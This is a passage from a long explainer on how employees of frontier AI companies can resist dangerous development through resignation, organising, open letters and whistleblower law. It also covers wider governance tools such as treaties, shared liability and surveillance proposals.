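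In Alexander's examples, the main harm comes from the worse side winning, while in Pace's, the thing each side is building could kill everyone no matter who has it. Which examples fit AI better depends partly on how likely a careful company's AI is to be safe. The comparison with Ukraine fits better if it almost certainly would be, and Pace's if it probably would not. But even people who agreed on the odds might disagree about whether good intentions can justify building such a thing at all. Pace ended with an employee who must choose whether to quit an AI safety company that has decided to build a doomsday device itself because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

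## What one employee can do, alone and with others

An employee who thinks her company is building something dangerous can quit, keep quiet or try to change what the company does. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes exit, which means leaving an organisation, from voice, which means trying to change it by complaining, persuading or protesting.

| What the employee does | Exit or voice | What it can change | Main risk to her |
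|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns quietly | Exit | The company loses her work | Lost pay and shares |
| Resigns publicly | Both | Colleagues and outsiders also learn why | Lost pay, and trouble finding another job |
| Refuses a task | Voice | One project slows, and her team notices | Losing influence or her job |
| Discloses wrongdoing | Voice | Regulators or the public get evidence | Dismissal or a lawsuit |
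| Organises with colleagues | Voice, backed by a threat of exit | The company faces demands from people it cannot easily replace | Dismissal |

Refusing a task works best when the task is clearly wrong. A company that fires a respected researcher for following her conscience may lose the trust of her colleagues, but it can instead move her to an unimportant job and wait. Safety researchers have a further difficulty, because they may object to the company's whole direction without ever being assigned an obviously harmful task.

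Employees who speak up have more power when they could leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after he allegedly misled its members. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. The signatories threatened to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. Staff at a frontier developer can evidently overrule its board, though in this case they used that power to support the chief executive.

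But exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman argued that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and would have complained the most if they had stayed. He had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways faced little pressure to improve because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

### Thresholds and cascades

Whether an employee speaks up may depend on how many others already have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of choice in "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. A cascade is a chain in which each person's act helps meet the thresholds of others, who then act too.

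Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, their two acts are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join. Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still riots, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant.

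The two crowds are almost identical, so the number of people who act can be a poor guide to how many are willing. Small differences also mattered when Granovetter gave the 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. The number who joined jumped from about 6 to nearly 100 as the standard deviation rose past about 12.2.

The model also shows why the way someone resigns can matter. Suppose 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and the one with threshold 0 leaves quietly before anyone has spoken. The other 99 stay silent, because each will speak only after at least one colleague has. If she leaves publicly and her colleagues count this as speaking up, the other 99 speak up one after another.

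Organisers can get past a gap in the thresholds by collecting promises in private. Each person in Granovetter's second crowd could promise to act if enough others promised too. All 100 promises would take effect together, because 100 people acting would meet everyone's threshold. An open letter published only after many people have signed it works in a similar way.

### An experiment on committed minorities

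"Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention" (2018), by Damon Centola and three colleagues, reports an experiment on how large a minority must be to change a group's behaviour. The researchers placed 194 participants in ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people. In each round, the software paired people up and showed them a photograph of a face, and each person typed a name for it. Pairs who chose the same name earned money, and pairs who did not lost some. Participants could not see what the rest of the group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

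The researchers then added confederates who always used an alternative name, whatever their partners typed. Minorities of about a quarter of the group or more overturned the established name, while smaller ones failed. In one case, the difference between failure and success was a single additional confederate.

Centola and his colleagues did not claim that the tipping point is a quarter everywhere. In their model it depends partly on how many past rounds people take into account. The participants also had no reason to prefer one name to another, and no employer who could punish them for switching. An employee who calls for a slowdown may lose money or influence even if everyone joins her, so a minority of the same size could easily fail inside a company.

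### When people hide what they think

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many participants. Opponents of communist rule had concealed their views, so each underestimated how many others there were. Once some protested openly, others could see that many people shared their views, and protesting became less dangerous.

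Public signals can therefore change behaviour even when people learn nothing new about the technology. If 80 of 100 engineers are worried but each thinks only 10 others are, an engineer who would speak up only if 50 colleagues joined her stays silent. A public statement by 30 of the worried engineers may correct her estimate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing a statement in July 2026. He wrote that it helped "establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it too.

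### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

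Andrias credits the campaign with this result in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, and the evidence supports her. The employees had asked for a specific decision, and Google made it within three months of the first reports, while they were still protesting. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, so the campaign mostly changed who did the work. In February 2025 Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

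A similar campaign failed in 2026. In April more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse all classified military work. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that Google nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon put its AI to "any lawful use" in classified work. So did OpenAI, Microsoft and several others. In May, British employees of Google DeepMind voted to unionise, partly because of their employer's military work.

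The second letter had far fewer signatories, but refusing had also become riskier for a company, so the smaller number may not explain why the letter failed. When Anthropic would not sign a similar deal without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the American government labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation it had previously used only for companies tied to hostile states.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

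In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

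The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this helped the statement attract so many signatures, because people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary. The statement had 1,224 signatories a day after it appeared, so the organisers must have collected most of them beforehand. A copy from September lists 1,386.

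According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by 28 July, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The count took staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. Those staff numbers include people in sales, legal and other departments, and the share among leading researchers was much higher. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division all signed.

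OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so. These endorsements are weak evidence that employees changed their employers' minds. Amodei signed the statement himself, and Anthropic had already called for the option of a joint slowdown. The statement did show each signatory how many others were willing to be named, which may have made it easier for them to speak later.

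### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by 2030. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

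About a week later, his post had more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he lost faith in its decisions. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".

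Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. That made his sincerity harder to question, although he still held shares in OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He was describing what his colleagues believed and where he thought the industry was heading, and had no misconduct to reveal.

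Many of those colleagues already agreed with him. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said what "we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. Connor Leahy, who decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2 and now campaigns for AI regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

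Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Within days, researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted warnings too. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which people reveal views they had been hiding.

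This is a reasonable description of what happened among employees, but later events had several causes.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence that Coxon's resignation caused it |
|---|---|
| Hubinger says publicly that Coxon is right (8 September) | Strong, since he was replying to Coxon |
| Employees ask executives to pause development | Fairly strong, though staff had been meeting to discuss the danger since July |
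| Amodei calls for slower development (12 September) | Mostly timing, and he had signed the July statement |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | None, because it happened first |

The break-in at Hugging Face in July had already alarmed researchers and the public. Without it, Coxon's post might have attracted as little attention as Sharma's letter. And if so many employees were close to speaking out, somebody else might have set off the same reaction a few weeks later. In that case, Coxon's resignation mainly made the reaction happen sooner.

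Its effect on policy is harder to find. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations and regulation, but Understanding AI noted that the House had just begun a seven-week recess and was unlikely to pass an AI law before the new year.

### Whether to quit or stay

Alexander defined SURA to include the view that safety-minded employees should quit, whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. Buterin says such an employee would stop working there immediately and explain her concerns to the world's media and governments.

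In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published in October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) made the case for quitting. Bengio is one of the researchers whose work on deep learning led to today's models. He wrote that he had long believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he asked researchers at frontier developers to consider whether they were doing the same. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He was also recruiting for organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI.

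Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. Another reason is replaceability. In a reply to *do you work at an ai lab please quit*, a reader who put the chance that AI will kill everyone at over 50% argued that a worried employee's replacement would probably be almost as capable but care much less about the danger. The reader wanted worried employees to still be there on the day when many of them might try to persuade their bosses to pause.

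That last argument depends on how many objectors remain. Suppose 30 of the 100 researchers working on a model would refuse to start an unsafe training run, and the company would have to cancel the run if 25 refused. If 10 of the 30 resign beforehand and their replacements would not refuse, only 20 objectors remain and the run goes ahead. To prevent that, the resignations would have to lead at least 5 other researchers to refuse.

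By May 2024, eight OpenAI employees known for their concerns about safety had recently left, according to Transformer, including two whom the company had reportedly fired. Jan Leike, who resigned, had co-led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across the company. We can't tell how much those who left would have achieved by staying, because Leike said his team was already struggling to get computing power.

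They stayed in the field after resigning. Leike moved to Anthropic and signed the 2026 statement while working there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also resigned, gave up shares so he could criticise OpenAI. After journalists reported the terms OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign, the company released former employees from promises not to disparage it. This is one of the few cases in which a resignation helped change a specific company policy.

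The effect of quitting also depends on the employee's job. If a pretraining researcher leaves, the next model may be released slightly later, but if a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour leaves, it may be released on time with less testing. Quitting is therefore easier to defend for people who work mainly on capabilities than for people who work on safety, unless the safety work does little except make a dangerous model easier to sell.

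Hirschman described how, when an organisation harms everyone, including people who have left it, a member may feel she has to stay to prevent something worse. The more harmful the organisation becomes, the more important her presence seems, so she may never leave. An employee can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign and telling someone who will hold her to it.

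#### The risk of speaking from inside

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, argues that employees should object loudly inside their companies and sometimes resign publicly. He thinks modest efforts of this kind have achieved a lot, partly because companies worry about losing talented staff.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had posted about the dangers of AI in the weeks after Coxon resigned. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

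OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, but it did not give details. Korbak said he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside organisation investigating the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports that Balesni denied what he took to be an accusation of leaking.

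Outsiders cannot settle this from what either side has published, but the effect on colleagues depends on what they believe happened. In Granovetter's first crowd, if fear raises everyone's threshold by one, the person whose threshold was 0 no longer goes first, so nobody acts.

### Alexander's proposal to organise

In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander proposed that AI employees who stay should organise. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees who want to hold their companies to safety commitments. Alexander suggested that they also use their rights under American labour law, without necessarily forming an official union.

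He thinks their main advantage is scarcity. A coffee chain can replace its staff, but a company that lost a dozen of its best AI researchers would struggle to replace them. Organised employees could demand independent evaluators or information about how a company divides its computing power. They could also make a company's promises more credible, because people inside would protest if it broke them.

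His most ambitious idea is for employees of different companies to make conditional commitments to one another. Suppose OpenAI wants to build a looped transformer, a design in which more of a model's reasoning may take place where people cannot read it. Executives might say that Anthropic will build one first if they don't. OpenAI's employees could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to also refuse to build one, and if both groups agreed, neither company would have to worry that the other was racing ahead.

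#### What American labour law protects

Alexander is right that employees do not need an official union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which normally means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machinists who had walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold. But a group without majority support cannot make the company bargain with it.

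The Act excludes supervisors, and the Supreme Court has excluded managers too. A researcher who assigns work to a team and uses her own judgement in directing it may count as a supervisor, whatever her job title. Many of the scarce senior people Alexander's plan relies on may therefore have no protection.

He also says a company cannot fire employees for striking over working conditions, but can replace them during the strike and fire them afterwards. This is slightly wrong. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), companies have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. But the strikers remain employees and are generally entitled to return when suitable jobs open up. Companies cannot permanently replace people who strike over an employer's violation of the National Labor Relations Act.

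Legal protection for collective action on AI safety depends partly on what counts as a working condition. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes Meta employees who petitioned in 2026 against the use of their computer activity to train AI. They were clearly objecting to how their employer treated them. A strike against building a dangerous model is less clearly about working conditions. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) extended protection to some political appeals that affect people as employees, but the Court said the connection could become too weak. Alexander accepts that a strike about the danger to humanity would probably be unprotected. He suggests starting with the automation of researchers' own jobs, which is much closer to an ordinary labour dispute.

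He adds that employees could call their group a "research council" if "union" sounded too adversarial. The name makes no legal difference. But the Act forbids a company from dominating or funding an organisation that deals with it over working conditions, so executives who liked the idea could not simply set up a council themselves.

Agreements between employees of different companies are the riskiest part of the plan. American antitrust law largely exempts unions that act alone in their members' interests. But the Supreme Court held in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945) that the exemption does not cover a union that joins with companies to restrict competition. It added in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a union can lose the exemption by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others. If executives at OpenAI and Anthropic quietly encouraged their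 employees to agree on a slowdown, a court could treat the arrangement as a deal between the companies.

Alexander recognises that his looped-transformer example may be borderline legal. He would welcome it anyway, since the publicity would help and he expects any penalties to be weak. That seems too relaxed, because antitrust violations can be crimes, and a company that wins a private lawsuit can recover three times its losses.

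#### Whether organising would work

Andrias, a professor of labour law at Columbia University, agrees with Alexander that AI engineers have unusual leverage, but she is more pessimistic about the law. Employers often fire organisers illegally and face almost no penalty. American law also doesn't require a company to bargain with anyone but its own employees, which works badly in an industry spread across many firms and contractors. Only 1.3% of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union.

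Alexander anticipates this objection and argues that legal protection matters little, because companies are reluctant to fire dozens of researchers at once. The dismissals at OpenAI don't refute this, since they involved three people. They do suggest that the first few organisers face more danger than the hundredth, and a cascade is easiest to stop when only a few people have joined.

Employees may also want something other than safety. Many hold shares that could lose value if their company slowed down, and in 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive. A campaign that began with automation could end with better severance pay and no change to the research. Alexander acknowledges that an agreement between employees at two companies would leave Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek free to continue, but he hopes governments could build on it.

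Alexander and Lovely expect this leverage to shrink as AI takes over more of the research. If they are right, employees who wait for more colleagues to join may wait until the company no longer needs any of them.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has barred frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company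 with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. The protections also do not cover a post on X, an interview with a newspaper or a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any role, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal.

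Federal law has a similar gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so the act should cover a researcher there who reports that the company has misled investors about the safety of its models. It would not cover a researcher who thinks the company has described the danger accurately but is going ahead anyway. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of serious AI dangers even when the company had broken no law.

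British law is broader in that it protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger and that disclosure is in the public interest. This could help staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Workers who go to the press must meet stricter conditions than those who tell their employer or a regulator. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

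Even a protected employee may find it hard to prove why she lost her job, so it helps to get legal advice before telling anyone. Alexander recommends Psst, a non-profit that connects technology workers with lawyers. He warns that people who complain internally and later leak the same information are easy to identify, and that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document.

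## Rules that bind everyone

Whistleblower laws help an employee report a danger, but they do not stop her company or its rivals from creating one. If any one of many actors can cause a disaster alone, persuading most of them to hold back is not enough. Preventing it takes a rule that also binds those who would never hold back voluntarily.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

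Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and he thinks we were lucky that these are very hard to produce. If the easy method had worked, physicists could not have kept it secret for long, because others would have discovered it too.

If one person in ten million would use such a bomb to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them, and everyone else's restraint would not save the cities they attacked. Bostrom finds it plausible that the share is more than one in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people. Threats of punishment would not deter them, because he is counting only people who would act even at great cost to themselves.

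Ordinary policing would not be enough either. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each of the 800, about eight would still succeed. At 99.9%, there would be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. To bring that chance down to 10%, the police would have to miss no more than about 1 attacker in 7,600.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk by only perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. For example, if the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, or 100 and 1,000, cutting the number of attackers from 1,000 to 500 prevents the disaster in only about 10% of cases.

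The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

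Cheap weapons are only one of the dangers he considers.

| Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear bomb anyone can make | A few hundred people who want destruction | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | A state that fears being struck first | An agreement that states can enforce |
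| Global warming several times worse than the real kind | Billions of people who each add a little | Limits on emissions in enough countries |
| A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who all thought it was safe | Better analysis beforehand |

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much more effective policing, and much stronger global governance. He thinks ending all technological development would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself, though he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He expects changing people's motives to give only partial protection. That leaves policing and global governance as the general remedies.

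Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. Software watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Global governance would also be necessary, since one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

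Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could help dictators survive and pressure everyone else to conform. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is an additional reason to develop stronger policing and global governance, not that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

The weight that reason deserves depends on probabilities nobody knows. Suppose a cheap weapon has a 2% chance of devastating the world this century, and universal surveillance would certainly prevent that but has a 10% chance of leading to permanent tyranny. Surveillance is worth the risk only if the devastation would be more than five times as bad as the tyranny.

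The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has seen no data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poisons, germs or hacking. He also worries about designing policy around extreme and unlikely cases. Bostrom argues against waiting for clearer evidence because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He suggests building the system in advance without using it fully, but a future government could easily start using it fully.

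Some dangers allow a much less intrusive rule. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This works only if the dangerous activity depends on something that few people can supply. Such a rule could work for frontier AI models, which require thousands of specialised chips, but not for a danger that requires only glass and batteries, because nobody could control their supply.

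### Two records of scientific self-restraint

Scientists have sometimes held back from research they thought might be dangerous, without surveillance or a world government. The suspension of recombinant DNA research began after the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment because colleagues objected. He had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until they understood the dangers better.

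As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the moratorium until about 150 people met at Asilomar in California seven months later. Those at the meeting replaced it with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

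Restraint was harder to maintain once speed mattered more. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones and started again. The Soviet Union was a more serious exception. Its government was starting a secret programme to make biological weapons with the new methods when its scientists attended Asilomar.

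The biophysicist He Jiankui broke a similar understanding in 2018. In 2015, an international summit had declared it irresponsible to use gene editing to create babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, news broke that He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators found that he had raised his own money, forged an ethics review and avoided supervision. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, but none had spoken out publicly.

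A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited human embryos a crime. The understanding among scientists did not stop the first case, but legal penalties and nearly universal condemnation have probably discouraged imitators.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
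| Number of actors | Few laboratories with the skills | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | A handful of companies |
| Visibility | Scientists in a small field knew one another's work | One team could work in secret | Outsiders can see data centres, but not what runs on them |
| Funding | Mostly public grants | Money the scientist raised himself | Private investors and customers |
| Cost of waiting | Seven months' delay to some experiments | Loss of the chance to be first | Loss of customers, investors and part of a lead |

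He Jiankui's case shows that a person's willingness to wait depends on what they themselves would lose by waiting. Patients would have lost little if he had waited, because the parents already had safer ways to avoid passing on HIV, but a rival might have taken the fame he expected. Like recombinant DNA research, AI development involves few actors, but AI developers have much stronger reasons to go ahead, and no single funder can stop them.

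### Treaties that begin when enough countries join

If countries would not hold back voluntarily, a treaty can change what they gain by doing so. Scott Barrett studied how treaties do this in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Suppose each of ten countries can take a precaution that costs it 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A country that acts alone loses 2.5. If all ten act, each gains 6.5, but a country that stays out while the other nine act gains 9.

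A minimum-participation clause lets a treaty take effect only if a set number of countries join. If all ten must join, any country's refusal stops the treaty, so each gains 6.5 by joining and nothing by refusing. But the threat to abandon the treaty is not fully credible. If one country refuses, the other nine can still gain 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. Countries therefore still have a reason to leave until only four members remain. Those four gain 0.5 each, and if one left, the other three would lose by continuing. A treaty among four countries is worth 26 to the world, compared with 65 for a treaty among all ten.

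Penalties for staying out can solve this problem. In the example, any penalty above 2.5 makes joining the better choice. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer took effect once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. A trade ban by only two or three countries would do little harm to outsiders, so the ratification threshold ensured that members made up enough of the market before the restrictions began. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

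A treaty among four countries out of ten may achieve almost nothing if a single outsider can cause the whole harm, for example by releasing a dangerous model.

A treaty also needs some way to detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union broke it with a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden until scientists defected. The later Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. They could not confirm that members had no undeclared weapons, and they found serious gaps in what Syria had told them.

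### Liability shared across an industry

Companies also take more care if they have to pay for the harm they cause. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves society $2.5 billion on average but the developer only $250 million, so the developer does not take it.

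Suppose ten developers of the same size must share the cost of any disaster that one of them causes. The other nine save $2.25 billion between them if the first takes the precaution, so they have a strong reason to insist on it or even pay for it. American nuclear power companies have a similar arrangement. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a common fund, up to a limit. The total available is roughly $16 billion.

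Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes something similar for AI. The government would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together, and would bar them from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout argues that one serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives developers another shared interest in safety.

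Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for part of the damage. Trout therefore expects insurance to reduce harm only when the insurer monitors its customers well enough to outweigh this effect. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. Insurance could not deter a company from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to collect the payment.

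### When one country can act for all

Solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, creates a different problem because it may be cheap enough for one country to do alone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this a "free-driver" problem in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015). The country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

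Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the amount of cooling and require more than a simple majority to increase it. Suppose each tenth of a degree too much does a country harm *h*, and each tenth too little does it harm *l*. A further tenth is worthwhile overall if the countries that want it would gain more in total than the others would lose. This is true when the share in favour is greater than

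*h* / (*h* + *l*).

If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, an increase should need the support of 75% of countries.

Suppose ten countries want 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 tenths of a degree of cooling, with *h* = 3 and *l* = 1.

| Who decides | Cooling | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| The country that wants the most | 1.0 degree | 135 |
| A simple majority | 0.5 degrees | 45 |
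| A 75% majority | 0.3 degrees | 37 |

The rule works only if the country that wants a full degree accepts the result, and a country that feared a deadly heatwave might ignore the vote. The rule also gives every country an equal vote and assumes that all would suffer equally from a given error. Countries would probably argue about both.

### Groups that govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people can sometimes enforce rules without a central authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described shared resources that had survived for centuries, including a pasture in the Swiss village of Törbel like the one in Hardin's example. Since 1517 the village had forbidden anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and could keep half of each fine.

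Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, solved a similar problem in the 1970s by drawing lots for the best fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day. Anyone who took the wrong spot would soon meet the person whose turn it was, so cheating was easy to detect. Ostrom found that successful groups usually knew who was entitled to use the resource and let the users help make the rules. They also monitored one another and punished first offences lightly. She also described failures, including Turkish fisheries where so many newcomers arrived that the fishers couldn't agree on limits.

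Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so they are more like the fishers of Alanya than a large anonymous crowd. But villagers who overuse a pasture harm themselves and their neighbours, while a dangerous AI model could harm people who have no say in the developers' rules. Light punishment for a first offence also makes little sense if that offence could cause a catastrophe.

### Agreements and laws on AI in December 2026

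Governments and companies have put some of these tools into practice for AI and proposed others.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | How a breach might come to light | What happens to those outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise | Evaluators see it from inside the company | Nothing |
| Amodei's proposed American law | Frontier developers | Tests, audits and embedded evaluators | China faces limits on chips and data centres |
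| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Internal teams and outside auditors | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue | Neither government has accepted limits on AI | One side may report an incident to the other | Other countries have no role |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | Incident reports and official evaluations | They avoid its duties but cannot offer models there |
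| California and New York laws | Large frontier developers covered by each state's law | Incident reports, and whistleblowers in California | Nothing |
| Location checks on chips (proposed) | Sellers and buyers of exported American chips | A chip fails to confirm where it is | They have to use other chips |

#### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three levels of agreement. First, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR much the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He said the steps don't have to happen strictly in that order.

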